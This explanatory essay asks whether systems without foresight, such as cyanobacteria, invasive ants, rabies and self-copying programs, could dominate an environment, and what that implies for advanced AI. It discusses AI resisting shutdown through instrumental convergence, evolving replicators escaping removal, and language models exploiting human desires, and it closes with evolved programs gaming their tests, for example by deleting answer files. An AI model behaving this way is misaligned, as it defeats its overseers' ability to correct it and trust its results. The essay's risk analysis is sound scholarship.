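# Could a less intelligent system without foresight dominate its environment, and what follows for advanced AI?

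## What would it mean for a system without foresight to dominate?

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their world. A system might cause this without being more intelligent than people or planning far ahead, though most accounts of how it could happen assume both. Weeds, pests and microbes don't plan, yet many have spread widely despite long human efforts to clear them away.

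The usual argument starts from the human case. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans owe their dominant position to their cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and if machines surpassed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. Some writers call this the gorilla problem. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* adds that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance, whereas AI developers are trying to build something that outsmarts them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to a review in The Next Web, asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy among machines of substantially greater intelligence.

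If the argument is sound, it shows that superior intelligence is enough for domination, but not whether it is necessary. Two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up that question in a 2026 paper. Their example, in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, is the rabies virus, which has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects even though they are all more intelligent than it is. This is limited evidence, since manipulating a host falls well short of dominating an environment. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger from evolving AI is further off than they do, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he agrees that the debate focuses too narrowly on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

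### Intelligence, foresight and drive

Intelligence is the ability to find actions that work across many different problems, including unfamiliar ones. A mechanic uses it when she works out what is wrong with an engine she has never seen.

Foresight is choosing an action now by representing its later consequences. A hiker uses it when she packs a raincoat under a clear sky because it might rain later. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, in an article from the University of Queensland, describes foresight more loosely as the ability to anticipate events and act accordingly. Pavlov's dogs, which learned to expect food at the sound of a bell, nearly fit this description. They don't meet the stricter definition, because a dog doesn't decide to salivate by comparing the results of salivating and not salivating.

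The philosopher Daniel Dennett's ranking of creatures by how they adapt, which Godfrey-Smith (2018) revised in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, helps separate systems with foresight from those without it. Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn within their lifetimes, by repeating what brought a reward and dropping what did not. Popperian creatures can test an action internally and reject it before it does any damage. Dennett counted as Popperian any animal that uses information from its surroundings to filter its new behaviour, including fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that simple Pavlovian conditioning would then qualify, and he argues that a Popperian creature needs some internal means of assessing consequences. People have one, and he finds it unclear whether any other animal does, though some mammals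 and birds are candidates. His stricter criterion fits the definition of foresight, and by that criterion nearly all living things lack it.

Drive is a persistent push toward one kind of outcome, whether or not the system represents that outcome. A houseplant bends toward the window, and if someone turns the pot, it bends back. Boudry's example is the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice enchants the broom to fetch water but has forgotten the spell that stops it, and when he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water.

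Each of these can occur with little or none of the others. The houseplant has a drive and nothing else. A car's route planner has narrow foresight, since it compares arrival times for journeys nobody has made yet, but it can solve no other problem and pursues nothing once the trip is over. Intelligence with little foresight is harder to find in a pure form, though some animals come close. Bees, whose brains are about one cubic millimetre, can learn to choose the larger of two objects and then apply the rule to a new pair of different sizes. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, New Caledonian crows learned to get food from a puzzle box by repeating whatever had earned a reward. They missed a shortcut they could have worked out from what they had already seen, which two-year-old children found. *Foresight beyond the very next event* reports that damage to the hippocampus, a brain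 region that supports memory, selectively impairs people's ability both to recall past episodes and to imagine future ones.

People disagree most about whether a drive to dominate comes with intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it does not. Such a drive is typical of systems shaped by natural selection, because their ancestors had to compete for resources, while developers and users select AI for usefulness, which tends to make it submissive and flattering. Other researchers reply that almost any long-range goal gives a planner reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which is known as instrumental convergence. This argument applies only to systems with long-range goals and the foresight to pursue them, so it doesn't cover a houseplant or a virus, whose drives have another origin.

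### The marks of domination

To dominate an environment is to take most of its available resources, to set the conditions under which others live, and to be hard to remove. Ivy in a neglected garden does all of this on a small scale. It takes most of the light and soil, whatever else grows there has to grow in its shade, and it returns after a careless weeding. The three marks work as tests:

| Mark | Question to ask | What would count against it |
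|---|---|---|
| Takes the resources | Does it use most of the energy, space, material or computing power on hand? | Rivals keep most of the supply |
| Sets the conditions | Do others have to adapt to it more than it adapts to them? | Others live much as they did before |
| Resists removal | Have determined efforts to clear it away failed, or would they cost more than anyone will pay? | Someone has a remedy at a bearable price |

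The answers depend on which environment is meant. Ivy that dominates a garden is insignificant in the county, and a gardener may be able to remove it in a weekend. Rabies does well on the third test, resistance to removal, but poorly on the others, because it takes a tiny share of the world's resources and most mammals never encounter it. Resistance to removal is weak evidence of domination by itself, because it is common among microbes. Smallpox, which Boudry cites, is the only human infectious disease that people have eradicated.

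Domination also differs from loss of control. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on a system, it might be impossible to switch off even if it used only a small part of the world's energy. People would have lost control of it, but it would still fail the first test. A system could also take up most of the world's computing power and remain under control, if its owners could shut it down whenever they chose.

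### Three kinds of system with little foresight

The simplest case is a replicator with fixed behaviour. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself which can make further copies. A basic computer worm, for example, is a program that sends itself from machine to machine and does the same thing on each. If nothing stops it and the number of copies doubles every hour, one copy becomes more than sixteen million within a day. But because every copy behaves the same way, a defence that stops one will stop the rest.

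A population under natural selection lacks that weakness. Its members differ, they pass on their differences, and some leave more copies than others, so the population changes even if no member learns anything. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes a software example called Tierra, built by the ecologist Tom Ray. Small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Shorter programs that copied faster spread first. Parasites, which needed other programs to reproduce, appeared next, followed by parasites of the parasites and forms of immunity. Selection matters most for the third mark of domination. When people try to destroy a varied population of replicators, the variants that best escape destruction reproduce, and Boudry considers this the more frightening version of Goethe's fable.

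A trained AI agent with a short planning horizon is a different case, because it may be very intelligent. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, to finish a task. At its core is a model whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train the model by reward. They let it make several attempts at a task, and a grader (a person, an automatic test or another model) scores each one. An algorithm then shifts the numbers slightly so that the model becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The cycle repeats over many tasks. This resembles the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which an animal repeats successful behaviour and abandons the rest. It would place the training process, though not necessarily the trained agent, on Dennett's Skinnerian rung.

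The planning horizon is how far into the future a system's choices take consequences into account. In the standard mathematics of training by reward, the algorithm tries to raise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. The developers choose γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives fifty steps later counts for about half of one per cent of the same reward now. The sum commonly stops when the task ends, too, so nothing that happens afterwards can raise or lower it.

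Training on a short sum does not prove that the finished agent has a short horizon, because the grader scores results, and an agent that also took next year into account could score just as well. An agent with a short horizon may still have some foresight. Within a single task, it may draw up a plan, find a flaw in it and drop it, though it may have no aims beyond that task. Being less intelligent than people and lacking foresight are therefore separate conditions. A worm meets both, while an agent might fall short of people only in how far ahead it looks.

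### Butler, Lem and Drexler

The idea that machines could rule without thinking is older than the computer. In June 1863, Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius" in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He argues that machines survive by being useful to people, much as plants and animals survive by natural selection. Watches may replace clocks, which will then die out like the extinct saurians. Butler concludes that humans are breeding their own successors. In place of intellect, these machines will have a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that engineers add to day by day.

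All three marks of domination appear in Butler's letter. Machines absorb a growing share of human labour, as more people spend their lives tending and improving them. People become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and Butler expects the machines to treat them kindly because they will need keepers. On removal, he calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible then "the mischief is already done". The letter is half joking, but the mechanism it describes is serious and doesn't require any machine to want anything. Its weakness, which Butler saw, is that the machines cannot reproduce without human help. People could therefore end the machines' rule by ceasing to build and repair them, if they were willing to do without them.

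Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, repeated Butler's prediction in 1951 but gave a different reason for it. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he cited *Erewhon* and expected machines to take control at some stage, because thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. His argument relies on superior intelligence, so it omits Butler's idea that machines could win without intellect.

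In Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible* (1964), a warship lands on the planet Regis III to look for a lost sister ship and finds swarms of tiny flying machines. One of the crew guesses that they descend from automata that another civilisation's ship left there millions of years earlier, and that these automata kept building modified versions of themselves and fought both the native life and one another. Hayles (2020), in *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*, explains that the automata ran on sunlight and smaller machines need less energy, so large numbers of simple machines beat bigger and more intelligent ones. Each member of a swarm needs very little cognitive power. Hayles notes that in computer simulations of fish and birds, each animal responds only to its four or five nearest neighbours, by rules that fit into a few lines of code, and the group still moves in complex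 ways.

Lem's swarm dominates its planet, and a heavily armed crew cannot clear it away. The story shows that the idea is coherent, but not that it is likely. Scarce energy explains why simple machines that needed little of it outlasted elaborate ones, but the swarm overcomes its human visitors largely because Lem gave it powerful electromagnetic fields that reduce its victims to the mental state of infants. A swarm that followed the same simple rules without this weapon might have caused the crew little trouble.

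Eric Drexler moved the idea from fiction to engineering in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology, or building things molecule by molecule, widely known. In a passage which the Foresight Institute reproduces, he imagines artificial "bacteria" that eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the grey goo problem. Drexler wrote that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that ones able to wipe out life might be "less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass". They could be superior in an evolutionary sense and have no other merit. Grey goo would pass every test of domination with no intelligence at all. Drexler warned that such replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

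By 2004 he was trying to calm the fear he had raised. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper on safe manufacturing that he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), runaway replicators remained possible under the laws of physics, but large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need machines that copy themselves.

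## Have organisms without foresight taken over environments?

Nobody has built grey goo, but organisms without foresight have taken over environments, in one case the whole planet. Four well-studied examples are cyanobacteria, the Argentine ant, a fungus that kills amphibians, and the rabies virus. Cyanobacteria show all three marks of domination, as does the Argentine ant in many of the places it invades. The fungus and the virus show only some of them.

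### Cyanobacteria and the Great Oxidation Event

Cyanobacteria are single-celled organisms that live on sunlight, and their ancestors were the first to produce oxygen through photosynthesis. Photosynthesis needs electrons to turn carbon dioxide into living matter. The earliest photosynthetic microbes probably took them from hydrogen and later from dissolved iron, and the supply limited how much life there could be. Cyanobacteria took electrons from water, which was almost everywhere, so cells could now use sunlight in far more places. They released oxygen as waste. *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025) dates the resulting rise in atmospheric oxygen, known as the Great Oxidation Event, to 2.4 billion years ago.

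Before the event, oxygen made up at most about one part per million of the atmosphere. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* puts the level afterwards at probably about 1 per cent, and *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* gives about 2 per cent for the long period that followed. Today it is 21 per cent. The oxygen destroyed much of the methane that had kept the planet warm, and at about the same time ice spread close to the equator. Kasting and Ji (2025), in *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth*, think the loss of methane explains why the glaciations and the rise in oxygen coincided.

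Older kinds of photosynthetic microbe lost ground, according to *Timing the evolution of antioxidant enzymes in cyanobacteria*. It is harder to establish how many other lineages declined. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* compared microbes from an oxygen-free habitat that resembles the early Earth with those in nearby water exposed to the air. The oxygen-free community was much more diverse, which suggests that oxygen reduced many ancient forms of life. But comparing two modern habitats cannot show how many lineages died out more than two billion years ago.

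The takeover was also very slow. Cells may have begun releasing oxygen as early as 3.5 billion years ago, about a billion years before it built up. Horne and colleagues explain the delay with a computer model of the Earth. While oxygen is rare, it and methane quickly destroy each other. Once there is enough oxygen for an ozone layer to start forming, the layer blocks the ultraviolet light that drives this destruction, and oxygen lasts about a thousand times longer in the air. In the model, the switch happens when

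N / √(r − C) > 6 × 10⁸

where N is the net output of photosynthesis, r is the flow of oxygen-consuming substances to the Earth's surface, and C is the net growth of the store of organic carbon in rocks. All three are yearly flows, measured by the amount of oxygen they would supply or use up. When the modellers made oxygen production start earlier, the Great Oxidation came later, because the microbes ran short of phosphorus. That phosphorus came mainly from the weathering of continents, which were still growing. Cyanobacteria had an enormous advantage, but geology largely decided when it would transform the planet.

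### The Argentine ant

The Argentine ant is native to the floodplains of the Paraná and Paraguay rivers in South America. Trade has carried it abroad since the nineteenth century. It probably reached Portugal in the 1890s, and it now lives on six continents, according to *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*.

The Argentine ant's main advantage is that, in its introduced populations, workers from different nests mix freely and hardly ever fight. Ants recognise nestmates by waxy chemicals on their bodies, and in many species workers attack strangers from neighbouring nests. Introduced Argentine ants instead form supercolonies, networks of nests with many queens that can stretch for hundreds or thousands of kilometres. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* explains that a colony that avoids these fights can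 put more into growth and so outnumber native ants.

Other invasive ants also form supercolonies, which makes the trait less likely to be a coincidence. *The underdog invader* reports a single supercolony of the tawny crazy ant spanning more than 2,000 kilometres of the southern United States, and one of the big-headed ant spanning up to 3,000 kilometres of north-eastern Australia.

Argentine ants tolerate workers from their own supercolony but fight those from others. Researchers can therefore identify a new population's supercolony by putting its workers together with ants from known supercolonies and watching whether they fight. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* (Hayasaka, Kato and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on ants found in 2021 in Nara, an inland part of Japan.

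Where the Argentine ant settles, native ants commonly become much scarcer. *Verification of Argentine ant defensive compounds and their behavioral effects* reports that the number of insect and other arthropod species also falls, sap-feeding pests multiply, and pollinators face a new competitor. The ant doesn't succeed everywhere, and its success may depend on which native ants it meets. *Do Dominant Native Ants Outcompete the Invasive Argentine Ant* describes dominant native species as a possible check on it.

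Invasive ants are difficult to get rid of. According to *First Test of a Potential Biological Control Agent of Argentine ants*, insecticides work against them only over small areas and usually have to be reapplied, and the ants often return to places that people had cleared.

### The chytrid fungus

In December 1996, a field biologist returned to a study site in a protected part of Central America. The habitat was intact and the weather was perfect for frogs, but *Witnessing extinction in real time* describes frogs dying in the researchers' hands, and dozens more dead or dying over the following weeks. The cause was *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, a microscopic chytrid fungus that infects amphibian skin. Scientists identified it in 1998. It probably came from Asia, and people helped spread it through trade.

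The most cited estimate of the damage comes from a 2019 assessment by Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*. They combined the international Red List of threatened species with published studies and expert judgement from around the world, and concluded that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of all known amphibians. Of these, 90 were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone knew the cause. Of the 292 surviving species with a known trend, only 60 showed any recovery, and most recoveries were small.

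The fungus was so destructive because it infects many species, passes easily between them and stays highly lethal. It also survives in the environment and in host species that tolerate it, so it doesn't die out when a vulnerable species collapses. Many amphibians had no effective defence against it, which for a parasite is much like having no enemies. Nobody has reported declines from the disease in Asia. Long exposure may have given Asian amphibians better defences, though scientists also know less about amphibian populations there. The fungus dies when it dries out, and species in wet regions suffered most.

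The figure of 501 is disputed. Lambert et al. (2020) tried to rebuild the assessment's evidence ratings from its own published data, and more than half of the ratings changed. Many species went from several lines of evidence to expert opinion alone. Even by the original ratings, only 4.6 per cent of the species had good sampling from before and after the decline. Scheele, Garner and colleagues (2020) replied that this re-analysis was too narrow and stood by their figure. *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species* had earlier found confirmed disease in only 15 per cent of the 421 species that the Red List described as threatened by it.

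Some of these gaps were unavoidable, because nobody could test for an unknown fungus in the 1980s. The number is best treated as an expert estimate that outsiders cannot check species by species. Lambert et al. accept that the disease has badly harmed amphibians, and some individual collapses are well recorded. A related fungus reached the Netherlands, probably through the pet trade, and within seven years one salamander population had fallen by 99.9 per cent, according to *Expanding Distribution of Lethal Amphibian Fungus Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in Europe*.

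### The rabies virus

Rabies kills about 60,000 people a year, and almost everyone who develops symptoms dies (Lian, Hueffer and Weltzin, 2022, *Interactions between the rabies virus and nicotinic acetylcholine receptors*). Infected animals often become restless and aggressive, and they pass on the virus in their saliva when they bite.

The rabies virus can interfere with an animal's nervous system, though it has none of its own. Nerve cells carry receptors for acetylcholine, a chemical they use to signal to each other. Part of the protein on the virus's surface resembles a snake toxin that blocks these receptors. *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region* reports that fragments of this protein blocked the response to acetylcholine in the laboratory and changed the behaviour of roundworms. Mice moved around more after researchers injected the fragments into their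 brains.

Natural selection seems to have shaped this mechanism. When rabies adapts to a new host species, selection appears to favour changes right beside the stretch of protein that probably touches the receptor, according to *Structural overview of lyssavirus glycoproteins, antibodies, and receptors*. The explanation is still incomplete, because increased movement in mice is not the same as biting, and the virus also attaches to several other kinds of receptor.

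A host's intelligence gives it little protection against the rabies virus, because the virus acts on the chemistry that intelligence depends on. A dog that could solve harder problems would still have the same receptors. Müller, Szathmáry and Steels, who use rabies as their example, see similar vulnerabilities in people, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Their examples include the appetite for sugar, the brain's sensitivity to THC (the main drug in cannabis), and the desire for affection, which language models can already exploit.

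However, rabies manipulates its hosts only crudely. It makes an infected animal more likely to spread the virus, but it cannot direct the animal to a particular place or change how it affects the animal when something goes wrong.

### How the four compare

| Organism | Takes the resources | Sets the conditions | Resists removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | Yes. They and plants do most of the world's photosynthesis | Yes, for nearly all life | Yes. Nobody has tried, and the cost would be unbearable |
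| Argentine ant | Yes, in many places it invades | Yes, for native ants and some other insects | Mostly. Clearing works only over small areas |
| Chytrid fungus | No. It uses little beyond its hosts | Yes, for vulnerable amphibians | Yes, so far, in the wild |
| Rabies virus | No. It holds no territory | Only inside an infected animal | Largely. It persists in many countries |

The table counts plants alongside cyanobacteria because the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis descend from cyanobacteria. *Exploring productivity hotspots in the Precambrian biosphere* identifies both as today's dominant primary producers, the organisms that make the food most others live on.

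The fungus shows that an organism can wipe out other species without dominating their environment. It has probably driven more species extinct than the Argentine ant has, but when the frogs in a stream die, most of the food and space they used goes to other organisms.

### Is changing an environment the same as controlling it?

A critic could accept all of this and still deny that cyanobacteria dominated anything. Controlling something means adjusting it toward an outcome, as a thermostat adjusts a room's temperature. Cyanobacteria only released waste, and they couldn't have stopped or hastened the Great Oxidation. The ice that spread toward the equator can hardly have helped organisms that live on sunlight.

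There is some evidence that life regulates the air. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* points out that oxygen and methane exist together today in amounts that chemistry alone would not maintain, and that feedbacks may have held oxygen fairly steady after the Great Oxidation. A feedback can do this without foresight, as the float in a cistern stops the water at the right height. But some of the feedback came from rocks, which use up oxygen as they weather, and Kasting and Ji suspect that life, on the whole, destabilised the early climate. The critic is probably right that cyanobacteria controlled very little.

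The microbes poisoned by oxygen from cyanobacteria lost their habitat as completely as if something had planned it. Müller and his colleagues use the episode as an example of catastrophe without intention. Domination, as the three marks define it, only requires that others have to adapt more than the dominant organism does, so cyanobacteria qualify without controlling anything.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to fight back, because a system that counteracts interference is harder to stop. A thermostat turns the heating up if someone opens a window in winter, but a leaking pipe doesn't respond to the plumber, so it is easier to deal with, provided somebody notices the leak and can reach it. The organisms that took over their environments mainly beat rivals that also lacked foresight. Nothing alive 2.4 billion years ago could notice where the oxygen was coming from, and neither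 frogs nor native ants can work out what is displacing them.

People are the exception, and their role in these cases is mixed. They have failed to clear the Argentine ant from most of its range, and they have no proven way to control the chytrid fungus in the wild. But they also spread both around the world, without planning to, on ships and planes that took human planning to create. Neither the ant nor the fungus could have crossed an ocean so easily without them.

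### How often do newcomers fail?

Four striking successes don't show how often organisms like these succeed. Biologists have a better idea of the odds for introduced species, which are species that people have moved to a new region. The traditional estimate, known as the tens rule and dating from 1996, is that about 10 per cent of introduced species establish a lasting population and about 10 per cent of those become invasive, or about one in a hundred overall. The rule was based on small groups of plants in Britain and Australia, and larger studies have found much higher rates.

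*Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) covers animals that people had moved between the two continents. Jeschke's later paper, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, covers birds and mammals more widely. The last column is the product of the two steps.

| Group | Introduced species that establish | Established species that become invasive | Both steps |
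|---|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Vertebrates, Europe and North America | about 50% | about 50% | about 25% |
| Birds | 50% | 34% | 17% |
| Mammals | 79% | 63% | 50% |

These rates are probably too high. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff points out that many failed introductions never get into the records. Suppose biologists know of ten introductions to an island, five of which succeeded. If another forty species arrived and died out unnoticed, the true success rate was 10 per cent, not 50.

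Definitions of "invasive" also differ. Jeschke and Strayer counted species that spread, whereas the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES counts only those with documented harm. By that standard, IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers* (2023) reports more than 3,500 invasive species among more than 37,000 established ones, or just under a tenth. The share ranges from 6 per cent of plants to 22 per cent of invertebrates, and the panel thinks its counts are probably too low. That seems likely for plants, since IPBES lists 1,061 invasive species, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) worked with a database of 2,924. They found that rates vary greatly from place to place, and their research centre describes the rates as higher than previously estimated.

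Failure rates differ between groups. Birds and mammals that people introduce often establish themselves, but most established species have no recorded harmful effect. Domination must be rarer still. IPBES found at least 218 invasive species that had wiped out a native species somewhere, about one in 170 of all established introduced species, and wiping out a native species is still far less than taking over an environment.

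Low odds still produce regular successes when enough species are introduced. Biologists record about 200 new alien species a year. If one in 170 wipes out a native species somewhere, about one of each year's arrivals will eventually do so. Anyone arguing from the successes therefore has to estimate both the number of introductions and the odds that each succeeds. The Argentine ant is proof that a species without foresight can take over a landscape, but the next species to arrive may still be unlikely to do so.

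The IPBES figures also give some reason to think that brains help. Vertebrates are only 13 per cent of the invasive species it counted, but among those that caused local extinctions, 51 per cent are vertebrates and about 1 per cent are microbes. Part of the gap may exist because people notice the effects of cats and rats more readily than those of microbes, and part because many vertebrates hunt. Very few of these animals, if any, have foresight in the strict sense, but they do learn, and bacteria mostly do not.

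We cannot estimate a success rate from cyanobacteria, because the Great Oxidation happened once, on the only planet anyone has studied closely. Large animals need oxygen, so any that study their planet's past will probably find such an event, however unlikely it was.

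## How can a process that cannot plan solve hard problems?

Cyanobacteria split water with sunlight, and the rabies virus carries a protein whose shape interferes with nerve receptors. Either ability would be an achievement for a chemist, but the bacteria and the virus cannot reason. Both abilities came from natural selection, a process simple enough to write as one short equation.

### Three conditions

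*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the traits that cause this difference. While all three hold, the population evolves.

Suppose birds pick pale moths off dark tree trunks. If every moth were equally dark, there would be no pale ones for the birds to pick off. If the birds hunted by smell, colour would make no difference to survival. And if a moth's colour came from what it ate as a caterpillar, the survivors' offspring would be no darker than other moths' offspring.

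Natural selection requires very little. Lewontin points out that inheritance need not involve genes, since culture can also pass from parent to offspring. Resources need not be scarce either. If two strains of bacteria grow in unlimited broth and one divides faster, the faster strain will make up a growing share of the total.

Even bare molecules can evolve by natural selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, copied itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. When exposed to a substance that slows copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that started as one molecule in a million would make up half the mixture after about 78 minutes.

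### The replicator equation

The replicator equation turns the three conditions into arithmetic:

dp/dt = p(f − f̄)

Here p is one variant's share of the population, t is time in generations, and dp/dt is how fast the share changes. The variant's fitness, f, is the rate at which it multiplies, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The variant's share grows when f is above f̄ and shrinks when f is below it. The rate of change is proportional to p because every existing copy can make more copies.

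Suppose one bacterium in a million carries a mutation that makes it multiply 1 per cent faster than the rest. The ratio of mutants to ordinary cells then grows by about 1 per cent per generation, like money in a savings account. For the mutants to reach half the population, that ratio has to grow a million-fold:

e^(0.01t) = 1,000,000, so t = ln(1,000,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,382 generations

With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes about 138 generations. The mutant stays rare for much of this time. With the 1 per cent advantage, only about one cell in a thousand carries the mutation after 700 generations, so an observer could easily miss it.

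How long this takes in days or years depends on how quickly a generation passes:

| Replicator | Assumed generation time | Time to reach half, 1% advantage | Time to reach half, 10% advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying program | 1 second | 23 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fast-growing bacterium | 20 minutes | 19 days | 2 days |
| Fruit fly | 2 weeks | 53 years | 5 years |
| Human | 25 years | 35,000 years | 3,500 years |

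Generation time therefore matters more here than cleverness. Suppose a brilliant designer gave a human population only variants with a 10 per cent advantage, while bacteria had only chance mutations with a 1 per cent advantage. The designer's variants would spread ten times faster per generation, but bacteria go through more than 600,000 generations in the time humans take for one.

The sum leaves out the chance that a new variant dies out by bad luck while only a few copies exist. It also leaves out how the variant first appears, a step where a designer could have a larger advantage.

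### How small gains add up

One useful mutation rarely solves a hard problem, but once it has spread, the next step becomes much more likely. Suppose an ability needs two mutations, each occurring in one birth in a million, and the population has a million births per generation. Both will occur in the same newborn about once in a million generations. But if one is useful by itself, it can spread to nearly everyone within a few thousand generations. The second will then almost always arise in an individual that already has the first. If the ability needed ten mutations, getting all of them at once would take far longer than the age of the universe, while adding them one at a time might take tens of thousands of generations.

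The process needs a steady supply of differences. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a classic result by the statistician Ronald Fisher. If each variant's fitness stays fixed and nothing mutates, average fitness rises in every generation by

Var(f) / f̄

where Var(f) is the variance, a measure of how widely fitness differs across the population. When everyone is the same, the variance is zero and improvement stops. Mutation restores the differences, but most mutations do harm, so average fitness can also fall. Selection may not even settle on the best design. If mutations are frequent, a very fit variant whose offspring are mostly defective can lose to a less fit one that tolerates errors, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

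### Competence without comprehension

A nineteenth-century critic complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the maker of living things. Dennett (2009) quotes the complaint because he thinks it describes the theory accurately. His later essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* compares Darwin's idea with Turing's. Computers were once people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work by following mechanical steps, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett calls what both men discovered "competence without comprehension".

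His best-known illustration compares a termite mound with a church it resembles, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. Gaudí planned the church in advance, while no termite planned the mound. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this comparison credits human designers with too much foresight. If that is right, Gaudí was more like the termites than the comparison suggests, but the termites still built without a plan.

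Over millions of years, termites that built bad mounds left fewer descendants, so today's termites inherit the habits of those that built well, but not an understanding of why those habits work. Because the knowledge is stored in the lineage, it survives the death of almost any individual, but no termite can use it to design a different structure, such as a bridge.

Evolution can produce a working design that nobody understands. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the chip did so perfectly. Thompson then disabled the parts that were not connected to the main circuit, which should have made no difference, but the chip performed worse. The design apparently relied on a subtle electromagnetic effect that no engineer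 would have thought to use.

### Evolution inside a computer

Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, shows what selection can achieve without anyone choosing a goal. Ray wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and he placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The system flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

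Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed, and a single flipped bit could produce one. Ray's programs found their own parts by searching for short marker patterns. In one program, a mutation turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring of that length, which had no copying routine. Such an offspring could not reproduce alone, but programs in Tierra could run each other's code, so it used a neighbour's copying routine when its search found one.

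In the arms race that followed, a 51-instruction parasite got past the immunity of 79-instruction programs, and another type of program captured the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. Some of this type's descendants could copy themselves only next to similar programs, and 27-instruction cheats invaded these groups. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than Ray's original.

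Ray programmed none of these strategies, but he designed a world that made them possible. He explains that almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so he invented a language of only 32 instructions whose programs could survive mutation. He ran it on a simulated computer, partly so that nothing could escape. Tierra is good evidence of what selection can do in a favourable medium, but it gives little reason to think that everyday software would evolve as readily.

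Engineers usually want something more specific than survival, so they choose a score and breed the highest-scoring candidates. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 cases in which the results surprised the experimenters. One team evolved gaits that a six-legged robot could use if damaged, and asked for gaits that used each foot for different amounts of time. Evolution even found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which the team had thought impossible. The simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

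Other solutions scored well without doing what the researchers intended. Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed over the ground. He expected them to grow legs or slither, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over. An evolved repair of a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which the test counted as correctly sorted. In another project, a program deleted the files that held the right answers, after which every program got full marks.

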